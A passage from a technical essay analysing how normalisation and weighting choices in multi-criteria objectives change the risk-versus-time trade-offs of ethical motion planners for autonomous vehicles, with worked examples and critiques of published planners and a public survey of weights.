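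Standardisation doesn't prevent this. With D on the list, the standard deviation of mean risk rises from 0.0000239 to about 0.00042, the rate falls to about 11,600, and the car passes fast. One extreme option has less effect in a longer list, but the list has to be very long before B scores best again. If D joins 99 options split evenly between copies of A, B and C, the rate is still only about 50,000 and C scores best. If it joins 999, the rate is about 128,000 and B does. Under min-max normalisation, the rate is 12,000 however many ordinary options there are.

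Calculating the range from Pareto-optimal options alone would exclude D, because C is just as quick as D and safer. This defence is fragile, because if D were a tenth of a second quicker than C, it would be Pareto-optimal, the rate would be about 12,100 and the car would again pass fast.

### Rank reversal

Rank reversal occurs when two options swap order after a change that should not affect their order, such as adding a third option. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on the presence of an irrelevant third one (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*).

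They trace the systematic study of the problem to Belton and Gear's *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983), which showed that the analytic hierarchy process can reorder the existing options when someone adds one that is inferior or nearly identical to another. In its original form, the process divides each option's score on a criterion by the sum of all the options' scores on it. Three options scored on three equally weighted criteria, where higher scores are better, illustrate the effect.

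| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average share | Average share after adding a copy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Q leads at first, but adding a copy of Q puts P ahead. The copy raises the sum for criterion 1 from 11 to 20 and the sum for criterion 3 from 18 to 27, but the sum for criterion 2 only from 11 to 12. Each score is divided by the sum for its criterion, so P, whose best score is on criterion 2, loses less than Q. The order would have stayed the same if all three sums had grown by the same factor.

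*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) states that some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method. In a study of supplier selection, Edalatpanah (2026, *PEJWAK*) identifies normalisation as the cause of rank reversals that occur when the set of options changes. Fixed limits prevent this kind of reversal because adding an option does not change the other options' scores.

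Mazurek and Calvo recommend normalising independently of the options, and they count division by the maximum as a way to do this. But for a component where lower is better, such as risk, division by the maximum depends on the options. Adding option D raises the largest mean risk from 0.00006 to 0.001, which cuts the rate from 200,000 to 12,000 and changes the choice from B to C. The advice works better for components where higher is better, because an option that is worse than another on every component cannot set a new maximum.

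Mazurek and Calvo report that Saaty, who devised the analytic hierarchy process, and Vargas defended rank reversal by arguing that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. D could do this, since it shows that an oncoming vehicle is close. But the planner should use that information to revise its estimates of the risks of B and C, not to accept more risk for each second saved.

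### Preferences that form a cycle

Normalising each list separately can also produce cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prove this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. That person scores each option under every theory, weights each score by the probability they give that theory, and adds up the results. The mathematics is the same for a planner, with components in place of theories.

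The proof uses a list with only two options. Normalisation then makes the gap between them the same size on every component, so each component counts with its full weight towards the option that scores better on it, however large or small the original gap was.

The car example contains a cycle of this kind. Take delay, mean risk and greatest harm with equal weights, and bring back the option of squeezing past within the lane, with a delay of 2 seconds, a mean risk of 0.00008 and a greatest harm of 0.5. In pairs, the results are:

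- B beats C, because it is better on mean risk and greatest harm.
- C beats squeezing past, because it is better on delay and mean risk.
- Squeezing past beats B, because it is better on delay and greatest harm.

The planner always prefers one of the other options to the one it holds. With fixed normalisers, each option has the same total whatever it is compared with, so the planner's preferences cannot form a cycle.

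### A planner that normalises each scene afresh

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a normalisation "narrow" if it uses only the options in the current decision and "broad" if it covers all the decisions a person might face. They reject narrow methods partly because of the cycles, but mainly because such methods cannot treat some decisions as having higher stakes than others. A lie may matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kantianism, but a narrow method gives both theories the same spread in every decision.

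In a planner, the same fault hides how dangerous a scene is. Suppose the car meets the cyclist in three places. The options' delays are 12, 4 and 0 seconds in each place, but their risks are a hundred times lower than usual on a wide, quiet road and a hundred times higher on a blind bend.

| Scene | Mean risk of A, B and C (units of 0.00001) | Seconds per unit of risk if normalised afresh | Choice if normalised afresh | Choice at a fixed 210,500 |
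|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 0.003, 0.02, 0.06 | 21 million | B | C |
| Ordinary road | 0.3, 2, 6 | 210,500 | B | B |
| Blind bend | 30, 200, 600 | 2,105 | B | A |

A planner that renormalises in each place gets the same values between 0 and 1 in all three, so it always passes slowly. With a fixed exchange rate between safety and time, it passes fast where the risk is negligible and waits on the bend. The recalculated rate is lowest on the bend, where a designer would least want the car to trade safety for time.

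The choice can also change within one manoeuvre. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates a new list of candidates at every time step. If such a planner also recalculated its ranges each time, the car could switch between passing slowly and passing fast on an unchanged road, because an option like D might appear in one list and be missing from the next. An engineer who added candidates to make the driving smoother would probably also widen the ranges, and so accidentally change the trade-off between delay and risk.

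### The equal-say argument

There is a principled argument for normalising by spread, which is that it gives every component an equal say. It runs as follows:

1. The components have no common unit, so nothing determines how much of one is worth a unit of another.
2. Without a common unit, each component deserves equal influence over the choice.
3. A component's spread measures its influence.
4. The designer should therefore give the components equal spreads before weighting them.

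Versions of this argument come from work on combining the preferences of different people. Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility function, whose unit is arbitrary, so they can't simply add one person's utility to another's. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove in *Relative Utilitarianism* that only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. That rule scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them, which is min-max normalisation with equal weights.

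Dhillon and Mertens settle for a weaker form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They explain why with a quotation at the head of their abstract. If the only evidence about people is their preferences, the strength of a preference between two options can be inferred only from how both compare with other options. Under relative utilitarianism, the other options are therefore the only source of this information.

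Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a related rule for two people bargaining with a known fallback if they fail to agree. They prove that only one solution satisfies a set of four axioms, and that it gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain over the fallback. This rule equalises the normalised gains instead of adding them, so it is not a weighted sum.

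It is also less sensitive to bad options. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the idea to more people with an axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives "other than ideal point", where the ideal point lists the best that each person could get. If the car's fallback were a delay of 12 seconds and a mean risk of 0.00006, adding D would change neither the ideal point nor the choice.

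Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "equal say" to mean that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence over decisions. They argue that giving theories equal ranges does not achieve this. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth. Scaling by the range shrinks the ordinary differences in the utilitarian theory because of its rare extremes, just as including D shrinks the differences in risk between A, B and C.

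They prefer equal variances and offer two arguments for them. The first treats the scores that a theory gives to n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence, so the argument measures a theory's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point with equal coordinates. With two options scored 4 and 1, the nearest such point is (2.5, 2.5), about 2.12 away. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variances have equal influence. But this result depends on using straight-line distance. Using the largest difference on any one option leads to equal ranges instead, and adding up the absolute differences leads to equal average absolute deviations from the median.

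The other argument is based on voting power, measured as how much a slight increase in a person's credence in a theory would improve their decisions by that theory's standards. Equalising variances gives every theory the same voting power. If only the chance of changing the decision counts, not the size of the improvement, the quantity to equalise is the average absolute difference between pairs of options.

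Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is best because it follows from the most natural version of each argument. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by someone who worked with them on the question, says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

### Whether the argument applies to a planner

The claim that no common unit exists is hard to defend for delay and expected harm. Both have a clear meaning, and people can compare amounts of them directly, by swing weighting or by putting a price on each. Their answers are unreliable, as Baron's shoppers showed, but a rough answer may be enough. Anyone sure that the rate should be above 470,600 seconds per unit of risk knows that the car should wait, whatever the ranges are. The claim is easier to defend for the risk gap, since few people know what a unit of it is worth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues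 speculate that their method could combine goods that cannot be compared, such as human welfare and the environment.

It's also unclear why components should have equal influence. Fairness may require giving each person an equal say, but that reason doesn't apply to a component such as delay. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that nobody can be unfair to a theory. They reply in part that without equal say, a theory that someone finds almost certainly false could determine every decision if it implied enormous stakes. A term in a planner's objective can also swamp the others because of its units, but a sensible exchange rate fixes that without giving the terms equal influence.

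The effect of giving components equal influence also depends on how the designer divides them up. If the sum includes mean risk, the risk gap and delay, equal influence for each component means that risk has about twice as much influence as delay.

Scaling terms to equal ranges can be unfair even when the terms are different people's risks. In the three-option example, the occupant's risk has a range of 2.8 and the cyclist's a range of 8.6. Scaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes expected harm to the occupant count about three times as much as the same amount of harm to the cyclist, because the cyclist has more at stake in the choice. The two risks were already on a common scale and needed no normalisation.

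Spread is also a poor measure of how much a term influences a choice. With D on the list, delay and mean risk both have a range of 1 after min-max normalisation. But among A, B and C, the only options worth considering, delay differs by up to 1 and risk by less than 0.06, because nearly all of the spread in risk separates D from the others. Deleting the delay term makes the car wait. Deleting the risk term leaves C tied with D for first place, so risk does little more than break that tie. Scaling the terms to equal variance gives much the same result, since A and C differ by about 2.4 standard deviations in delay but only 0.14 in risk.

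The voting-power argument also assumes that the division of credence among the theories is unknown and that all options are equally likely to win. A planner's designer knows the weights and can inspect the options, so they can measure influence directly with the removal test.

Giving two components equal spreads is still a reasonable start when nobody can compare them. But people can roughly compare delay and harm, and equal spreads replace that judgement with a number that depends on which options happen to be available.

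### Weights calculated from the data

Some methods go further and calculate the weights from the options too. One makes each weight proportional to the component's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The entropy method does something similar. It first divides each option's value by the component's sum, as *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) explains. If p₁ to p_m are the resulting shares for the m options, then

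$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ln p_i$$

and the weight is proportional to 1 − E. If every option has the same value, E is 1 and the weight is zero. The more a few options account for the sum, the higher the weight.

A component that barely varies across the options does little to help anyone choose between them, which is why these methods give more weight to components that vary widely. But a weighted sum already reflects how much each component varies, so the extra weight counts that variation twice.

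It can also undo the normalisation. Standardisation gives every component a standard deviation of 1. If the designer then weights each one by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation cancels:

$$\frac{\text{sd}(f)}{\text{mean}(f)} \times \frac{f}{\text{sd}(f)} = \frac{f}{\text{mean}(f)}$$

The result is the same as dividing the raw component by its mean, so the spreads are unequal again. In the car example, this selects B. But if the designer records total travel time instead of delay, the coefficient of variation for time drops from 0.94 to 0.008, and the car waits.

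Ersoy and Keleş (2024), in *Comparison of multi-criteria decision-making methods with the same normalization procedure*, show how large the effect can be. One of their cases ranks five renewable energy sources in India on six criteria. The land each source requires ranges from 0.975 to 4,000, and this criterion has a weight of 0.17 under equal weights and 0.44 under the entropy method. In a weighted sum, switching from equal to entropy weights moves the source that needs the least land from third place to first, and the previous winner to third.

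The source that requires 4,000 comes last in the weighted sum under every set of weights they tried. Removing it and recalculating the entropy weights lowers the weight on land to about 0.34, so the worst option affects the weights used to compare the others, as D does for the car. Adding D to A, B and C raises risk's entropy weight from 0.43 to 0.56. This increase partly offsets the wider range, but B would need a weight of 0.89.

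Different formulas for such weights can give widely different results on the same data, although Ersoy and Keleş describe the weights as objective because they do not depend on anyone's judgement. In another of their cases, which compares eight robots, the entropy method gives maximum reach a weight of 0.11, while LOPCOW, a method based on logarithms, means and standard deviations, gives it 0.53. The weighted sum ranks Robot 2 first with entropy weights and Robot 7, which has by far the longest reach, first with LOPCOW weights, so choosing between the formulas is itself a judgement about how much reach matters.

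Liu et al. describe a vehicle planner that derives its weights on four ethical principles partly from data, by combining the analytic hierarchy process with the coefficient of variation. They report that the weights adapt automatically to changes in the environment. The car's response to danger can change while the weights stay fixed, as it did on the blind bend, so adaptive weights are not necessarily an advantage. If the coefficients of variation are calculated from the options in each scene, the relative importance of the ethical principles depends partly on which trajectories the planner happens to generate.

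### Fixed and recalculated normalisers

A designer can avoid these problems by choosing the normalisers once and using them in every scene. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes a ranking method of this kind, R-TOPSIS, in which the user sets lower and upper limits for each criterion before scoring the options. An option can then fall outside the limits, but this causes no problem in a weighted sum. If the car keeps the normalisers from the original three options, D has a normalised risk of about 17.5 and comes last, while B still wins with 0.63.

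Fixed normalisers take more preparation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that broad methods, which compare an option with all the options a person might ever face, are much harder to use because people rarely know how those options compare. They accept this because they want a standard for what is right, not a practical procedure. The problem is smaller for a planner, because its designer can record thousands of candidate trajectories in simulation and calculate the ranges or standard deviations from them.

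Using fixed normalisers keeps the exchange rate constant, but the rate may still be wrong. If the recorded trajectories include a few like D and the designer uses min-max normalisation with equal weights, the car will trade risk for time at about 12,000 seconds per unit of risk in every scene. The designer still has to work out the rate and decide whether it is acceptable.

Recalculating makes sense when a designer is exploring different weights for a single list of options, or when a solver needs numbers of similar size. In those cases, the software can convert the weights each time it changes the normalisers. When D appears, risk's normaliser grows by a factor of about 17.5, so its weight must grow by the same factor. If the weights started out equal, risk now has about 0.946 of the total weight, and the car still passes slowly. To do this conversion, someone has to choose a raw exchange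 rate that stays the same from scene to scene.

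## Risk, fairness and worst-case terms in one vehicle planner

The planner from the Technical University of Munich, which Geisslinger and colleagues described in 2022, uses fixed weights. It also scales the components themselves, dividing two of them by the number of road users and raising a third to a power. The same weight can therefore have a different effect on an empty road than on a crowded one. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, added a survey that asked members of the public what the weights should be, and compared more versions of the planner in simulation.

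### The planner's terms

The planner estimates a person's expected harm at each moment of a candidate trajectory and uses the highest value as that person's risk. Adding up the values would count one possible collision many times, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

Three terms then combine the risks of n people:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B\,\frac{\sum_i R_i}{n} + w_E\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2} + w_M\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

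Three of the planner's terms are the mean risk, the risk gap and a worst-case term that raises the greatest harm to a power γ. Geisslinger calls them the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, respectively. A fourth term adjusts for responsibility.

He combines several principles because each can give strange answers alone. Under the equality term, certain, maximal harm to two people scores better than a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them, because the first option harms both people equally. Under the worst-case term, certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 score better than a 50% chance of a harm of 1 for each person, although the certain harms are worse on average.

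Geisslinger describes gamma as an empirically determined factor that brings the average worst-case cost into a similar range to the other two costs. He gives no value for gamma where he defines the term. Geisslinger and colleagues don't give one either, and there is none in the README for the planner's code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

The value matters because a power changes the relative sizes of the harms, whereas dividing by a constant does not. In the cyclist example, the greatest harm averages 0.63 over the three options and mean risk averages 0.000028. A gamma of about 89 would make the two averages equal, and so would multiplying greatest harm by 0.0000437:

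| Option | Greatest harm | Raised to the power 89 | Multiplied by 0.0000437 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0.4 | almost 0 | 0.0000175 |
| B, pass slowly | 0.6 | almost 0 | 0.0000262 |
| C, pass fast | 0.9 | 0.000085 | 0.0000393 |

With the power, the term penalises only the fast pass and no longer distinguishes a harm of 0.4 from one of 0.6. A gamma of 10 would be much too small to match the averages, since the fast pass would still score 0.35. Reproducing the planner's trade-offs therefore requires gamma as well as the weights.

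### Dividing by the number of people

The division by n shrinks the two risk terms when most of the people nearby are in no danger. Suppose one person among n has a risk of R and the others have none. The mean risk is R/n. That person's risk differs by R from each of the other n − 1, and no other pair differs, so the average gap is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,R}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2R}{n}$$

Going from 2 people to 20 cuts the risk and fairness terms to a tenth. The worst-case term stays the same, because the exposed person would suffer the same harm in a collision, so it counts ten times as much relative to the other two.

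Within one scene, n is the same for every trajectory, so dividing by it cannot change which trajectory has the lowest mean risk. But it does change how much risk counts relative to any term that the planner does not divide by n, including delay. At 200,000 seconds per unit of mean risk, the totals for A, B and C are 12.6, 8 and 12, so the car behind the cyclist passes slowly. Suppose eight pedestrians are also on the pavement, where none of the three options endangers them. The occupant and the cyclist still face the same risks, but n rises from 2 to 10 and the totals become about 12.1, 4.8 and 2.4, so the car passes fast.

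Geisslinger's way of counting strengthens this effect. His set of risks has two entries for each encounter, one for the other road user and one for the car, so adding eight pedestrians would raise n from 2 to 18. He counts this way because the car may collide with several road users, while the planner considers only each road user's possible collision with the car. A single combined figure for the car's risks would be systematically higher than everyone else's and would distort the equality term.

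The planner could instead add up the risks without dividing. A trajectory that endangers twenty people would then have a risk term ten times as large as one that endangers two people to the same degree, whatever the number of bystanders. The sum matches the expected harm, but it makes the planner more sensitive to errors in its estimates. Geisslinger notes that the prediction model assigns small probabilities even to collisions that are practically impossible. In a dense crowd, these errors could add up and make the car too cautious. Dividing by a fixed number would not solve this, so the designer would also need to remove negligible risks from the sum.

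The equality term's range also depends on n. It can reach 1 only with two people, although Geisslinger writes that it runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of road users. The term is largest when half the people have a risk of 1 and half have a risk of 0. With 20 people, 100 of the 190 pairs then differ by 1, so the average difference is about 0.53. Another possible measure he mentions is the difference between the highest and lowest risk. It can reach 1 for any number of people, and a single exposed person would contribute R to it however many bystanders there were.

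### When added risk lowers the total

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Each person gets a responsibility r between 0 and just below 1. To check for a breach, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside someone's area, the planner can assign responsibility to that person. Motor vehicles also get a small r whatever they do, because their mass makes them dangerous to others.

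In the version of July 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract the sum of the products rR, multiplied by the same weight as mean risk. They do not divide this sum by n. A person's risk R therefore has the following coefficient in the mean-risk part of the objective:

$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r\right)$$

With two people and a responsibility of 0.9, this is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 times the weight, so increasing the responsible person's risk lowers the total. With ten people, any responsibility above 0.1 has this effect, and the small r that every motor vehicle gets might be enough. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the opposite, since they explain that sharing the weight keeps the planner from raising anyone's risk without a benefit. The printed formula may omit a division that the software performs, and their February 2023 journal article may print it differently.

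Geisslinger's dissertation divides the responsibility term by n and warns that without this safeguard the car could deliberately increase a responsible person's risk. The coefficient becomes

$$\frac{w_B\,(1 - r)}{n}$$

which is 0.05 times the weight in the same case and can never be negative.

However, the equality term can also reward added risk. Suppose a trajectory raises the lowest risk in the scene by a small amount δ and changes nothing else. Mean risk rises by δ/n, but the gap to each of the other n − 1 people narrows by δ, so the average gap falls by 2δ/n. The total changes by

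$$\frac{\delta}{n}\,(w_B - 2w_E)$$

For two people, raising the lower risk reduces the total whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on mean risk. For example, with both weights set to 1 and risks of 2 and 6, the mean is 4 and the gap is 4, so the total is 8. Raising the lower risk to 6 makes the mean 6 and closes the gap, so the total falls to 6 although nobody is safer. The worst-case term does not prevent this if the risk rose only because a collision became more likely.

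Geisslinger et al. used equal weights, as did Li and Okhrin, so both objectives had this fault. It affects the planner's choice only when some trajectory raises one person's risk without making the other terms much worse, which may be rare.

Geisslinger's dissertation weights mean risk at 0.53 and equality at 0.12. With these weights, raising the lowest-risk person's risk doesn't lower the total as long as nobody is responsible. But responsibility reduces the coefficient on mean risk without changing the one on equality, so raising that person's risk does lower the total if their responsibility is above about 0.55. The dissertation's safeguard covers the mean-risk term but not the equality term.

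### A survey to set the weights

Geisslinger obtained these weights from an online survey. He took from Rawls the idea that people judge a distribution more fairly if they do not know which position in it will be theirs. Each of the nine questions presented two options, and each option gave two imaginary people's probabilities of being harmed and the amount of harm to each. Participants acted as outside observers and picked the option they thought was better. The questions did not mention cars.

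One sample question compared these options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Mean risk | Risk gap | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | unharmed | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| B | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 | 20% chance of a harm of 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Mean risk is the same under both options, so the choice is between more equality and a less severe worst case. Someone who picks A accepts a gap that is 0.4 larger to lower the greatest harm by 0.4, which implies that they weight the worst case more heavily than equality.

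Geisslinger lists the cost differences for this question as 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The last figure is correct only if gamma is 1. With a gamma of 2, the worst-case costs would be 0.36 and 1, a difference of −0.64. The survey therefore produced weights for greatest harm with gamma set to 1, and a planner with a larger gamma applies those weights to a different quantity.

The three weights add up to 1, so all possible combinations form a triangle. Each question divides the triangle with a straight line, and the answer rules out the combinations on one side. If some combination fits all nine answers, Geisslinger takes the centre of the region that remains. If the answers conflict, he searches a grid for the combination that violates them least.

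Geisslinger excluded anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the 273 survey participants. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to mean risk, 11.7% to equality and 34.7% to the worst case. Individual weights on the worst case varied by about 85 percentage points, so the average does not show how much participants disagreed. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Geisslinger presents the survey as a demonstration of the method and does not claim that the sample is representative.

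For 80.6% of participants, some combination of weights fitted all nine answers. This would be expected for about 7% of people answering at random. The result is fairly good evidence that a weighted sum can describe how people answer such questions, but weaker evidence about driving, because the questions covered only two people and large risks.

### Carrying the weights to the road

The options in the nine questions differed by up to 0.5 on each of the three components, so the components had similar ranges in the survey and participants could see what they were trading. At the mean weights, lowering the greatest harm by 0.1 offsets a rise of about 0.065 in mean risk, ignoring the gap.

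Driving risks are much smaller. In Geisslinger's simulation with the survey weights, the car's own risk averaged 0.0000342. If the planner kept the same exchange rate and a gamma of 1, reducing the greatest harm by about 0.00005 would be worth as much as lowering mean risk by the full 0.0000342. In the cyclist example, weight times range would be almost 6,000 times as large for greatest harm as for mean risk. The greatest-harm term, which had 35% of the weight in the survey, would therefore decide nearly every trade-off with mean risk on the road.

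A designer could instead treat the survey weights as weights on ranges, like swing weights. Dividing each component by its typical range in driving would then preserve the balance participants saw between the terms. But it would also change the exchange rate between the terms by a factor of thousands, which participants never agreed to either.

Both conversions go beyond what the survey measured. Someone may care a great deal about avoiding the greatest harm when its probability is 20%, and hardly at all when it is 1 in 100,000. The worst-case term treats the two cases alike, and the survey did not include probabilities small enough that they could have revealed the difference. Asking about realistic risks would help, although people struggle with these too, as the study of car safety devices showed.

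The same weights also give different trade-offs when there are many bystanders, because the worst-case term then counts for more. This is a problem for Geisslinger's argument that results for two people extend to larger groups because the formulas do not depend on the number of road users.

Participants also had no say in how much risk the car should accept to save time, because the survey weights applied only within the risk part. In the simulation, the total cost was a weighted sum of the whole risk part, a penalty for departing from the target speed and a penalty for straying from the route. Geisslinger set these three weights, and so the balance between risk and speed, by experiment and kept them fixed.

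### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger compared six versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so he left out the responsibility term. Many of the hand-made scenarios were designed to be dangerous. In a 2023 planning competition based on CommonRoad, the winning programs solved 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

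The table gives the harm from all simulated collisions, added up on the 0 to 1 scale. Vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, are also included under other road users.

| Version | Harm to the car's side | Harm to other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
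| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish (car's own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The version without a term for risk, or expected harm, caused nearly twice as much harm as the one that minimised mean risk. The choice between selfish and shared risk mainly affected who got hurt. Compared with the selfish version, the survey weights raised harm to the car's side by 0.51 but lowered harm to others by 0.84, and vulnerable road users suffered less than half as much harm.

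The totals for mean risk, survey weights and the selfish version are too close to rank with confidence, because they span 0.64 and a single severe injury can add as much as 1. Similarly, Geisslinger and colleagues partly attributed discrepancies between the estimated risks and the simulated harm in their earlier equal-weight results to the small number of accidents.

The equality term alone protected vulnerable road users best, but it caused more total harm because the car's side suffered much more. This is to be expected, since the term depends only on differences in risk and not on the overall level. The car can also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road, which adds to the harm on its side in every version.

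The worst-case version did almost as badly as the version with no risk term. One likely reason is that it allows a higher chance of a collision if the collision would be slightly milder. But the weight on the whole risk part stayed the same, so changing the risk term may also have changed how strongly risk counted against speed. If the worst-case term varies more than mean risk, a planner that uses it alone will give up more speed to improve it. Geisslinger notes that slowing down or stopping can cause accidents in these scenarios, because the vehicles behind do not react. The worst-case principle alone therefore cannot be assumed to explain the total of 27.91.

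### How much the worst-case term contributed

The survey weights gave the worst-case term about 35% of the total weight, yet the resulting planner caused almost the same harm as the planner that used mean risk alone. Each of the four harm figures differs by at most 0.31 between the two. A weighted average of the three single-term results would give a total of about 20.1, compared with the combined planner's 15.21. Planners do not combine harm in this way, but the difference suggests that the worst-case term had little influence.

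Two planners can choose different trajectories and still cause similar harm. Geisslinger compared where the car would be after two seconds if it followed each principle's preferred trajectory. In some scenarios, the positions differed by more than 10 metres on average, and the worst-case principle had the largest average differences from the other two. The combined planner may therefore have made many choices that a planner using mean risk alone would not have made, in scenes where neither choice led to a collision.

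A regression table in the dissertation provides more evidence. Geisslinger fitted each term as a linear function of the other two:

| Predicted term | Fitted equation | Multiple correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk (B) | 0.716 E + 0.0013 M + 1.429 | 0.431 |
| Risk gap (E) | 0.256 B + 0.0007 M + 0.238 | 0.431 |
| Worst case (M) | 1.011 B + 1.436 E + 42.66 | 0.063 |

An ordinary least-squares fit with a constant passes through the averages of its variables, so solving the three equations together gives those averages: about 2.1 for mean risk, 0.8 for the gap and 46 for the worst case. The worst-case term is on average about 22 times as large as mean risk, and most of it is the constant 42.66. A term's influence depends on its spread, however, so these averages don't measure it.

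The slopes help here. If all three fits use the same data, the ratio of two terms' slopes on each other depends on their variances and multiple correlations:

$$\frac{\text{slope of } M \text{ on } B}{\text{slope of } B \text{ on } M} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)\,(1 - 0.063^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)\,(1 - 0.431^2)}$$

The left-hand side is 1.011 / 0.0013, or about 780, so the worst-case term has about 640 times the variance of mean risk and about 25 times the standard deviation. With weights of 0.35 for the worst case and 0.53 for mean risk, weight times standard deviation is about 17 times as large for the worst-case term. By this measure, the worst-case term should dominate mean risk, but the harm totals suggest the opposite.

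There are several ways to reconcile the two. For example, the regression may combine trajectories from many scenes, and greatest harm depends heavily on speed. If every trajectory on a motorway has a high greatest harm and every trajectory in a side street has a low one, the term varies a lot overall but hardly at all within either scene, and only variation within a scene can affect which trajectory the planner chooses.

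Mean risk may also matter most in the few scenes that produce collisions, because it is close to zero in most scenes and can rise sharply when a crash is likely. Mean risk could then determine the dangerous choices, which are the only ones that affect the harm totals, even if the worst-case term determines many of the harmless ones.

The units are also in doubt. Mean risk cannot exceed 1, but it averages about 2.1 in the regression, so the costs in the table must include some scaling. If that scaling differs between the terms, the ratio of 25 does not describe the planner.

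To settle the question with the removal test, Geisslinger would need to run a seventh version with the worst-case weight set to zero and the weights on mean risk and equality kept at 0.53 and 0.12, then count how many choices change. None of the six existing versions isolates the worst-case term this way.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Tolksdorf and colleagues use a simpler risk cost than the Munich planner, with neither an equality term nor a worst-case term. They include fairness by deciding whose view of the risk to count. With N other road users and time steps t, the collective version, which averages the car's view and the others' views, has this cost:

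$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{w_R}{2N}\sum_t d_t \sum_{o=1}^{N}\left(R^{\text{car}}_{o,t} + R^{\text{other}}_{o,t}\right)$$

Here the discount d_t lets the designer count later risks less. The inner sum divided by 2N is an average over encounters, like the mean risk in Geisslinger's dissertation. It has the same weakness, because a cyclist's risk counts a tenth as much against travel efficiency when the cyclist is one of ten other road users as when the cyclist is the only one.

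The planner adds up risk over time, whereas the Munich planner uses only the highest value. Five seconds close to a cyclist therefore adds more to the risk term than one second does. Halving the length of a time step also roughly doubles the risk term, so the designer has to adjust the weight unless the term for travel efficiency doubles too.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's view and for leaving its travel-efficiency criteria open. Including other drivers' view can change the manoeuvre. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty about its movements was low, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when that uncertainty was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of how other road users predict an automated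 car are still at an early stage.

The version that counted only the other road users' views produced the highest overall risk of the three, because it shifted a lot of risk to the car. Leaving the car's own risk out of the sum gives it a weight of zero, so the planner can accept a large increase in that risk for a small benefit to others. The collective version did at least as well on overall risk as the purely self-interested one.

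Li and Okhrin keep the ethical terms out of the reward altogether and hold them below a threshold as a separate cost. During training, their system solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\left[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\right]$$

where π is the policy, J its expected reward, D its expected ethical cost and η the threshold. The multiplier λ acts as the weight on the ethical cost, but the designer does not set it. It rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls, at the lowest to zero, while the cost is below it.

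This removes one scaling problem. If the designer multiplies both the ethical cost and the threshold by 100, the same policies satisfy the limit, and a multiplier one hundredth as large gives the same trade-off. Training may still behave differently, because the multiplier is now updated using differences between cost and threshold that are 100 times as large. The designer also has to choose a threshold that makes sense in the units of the cost.

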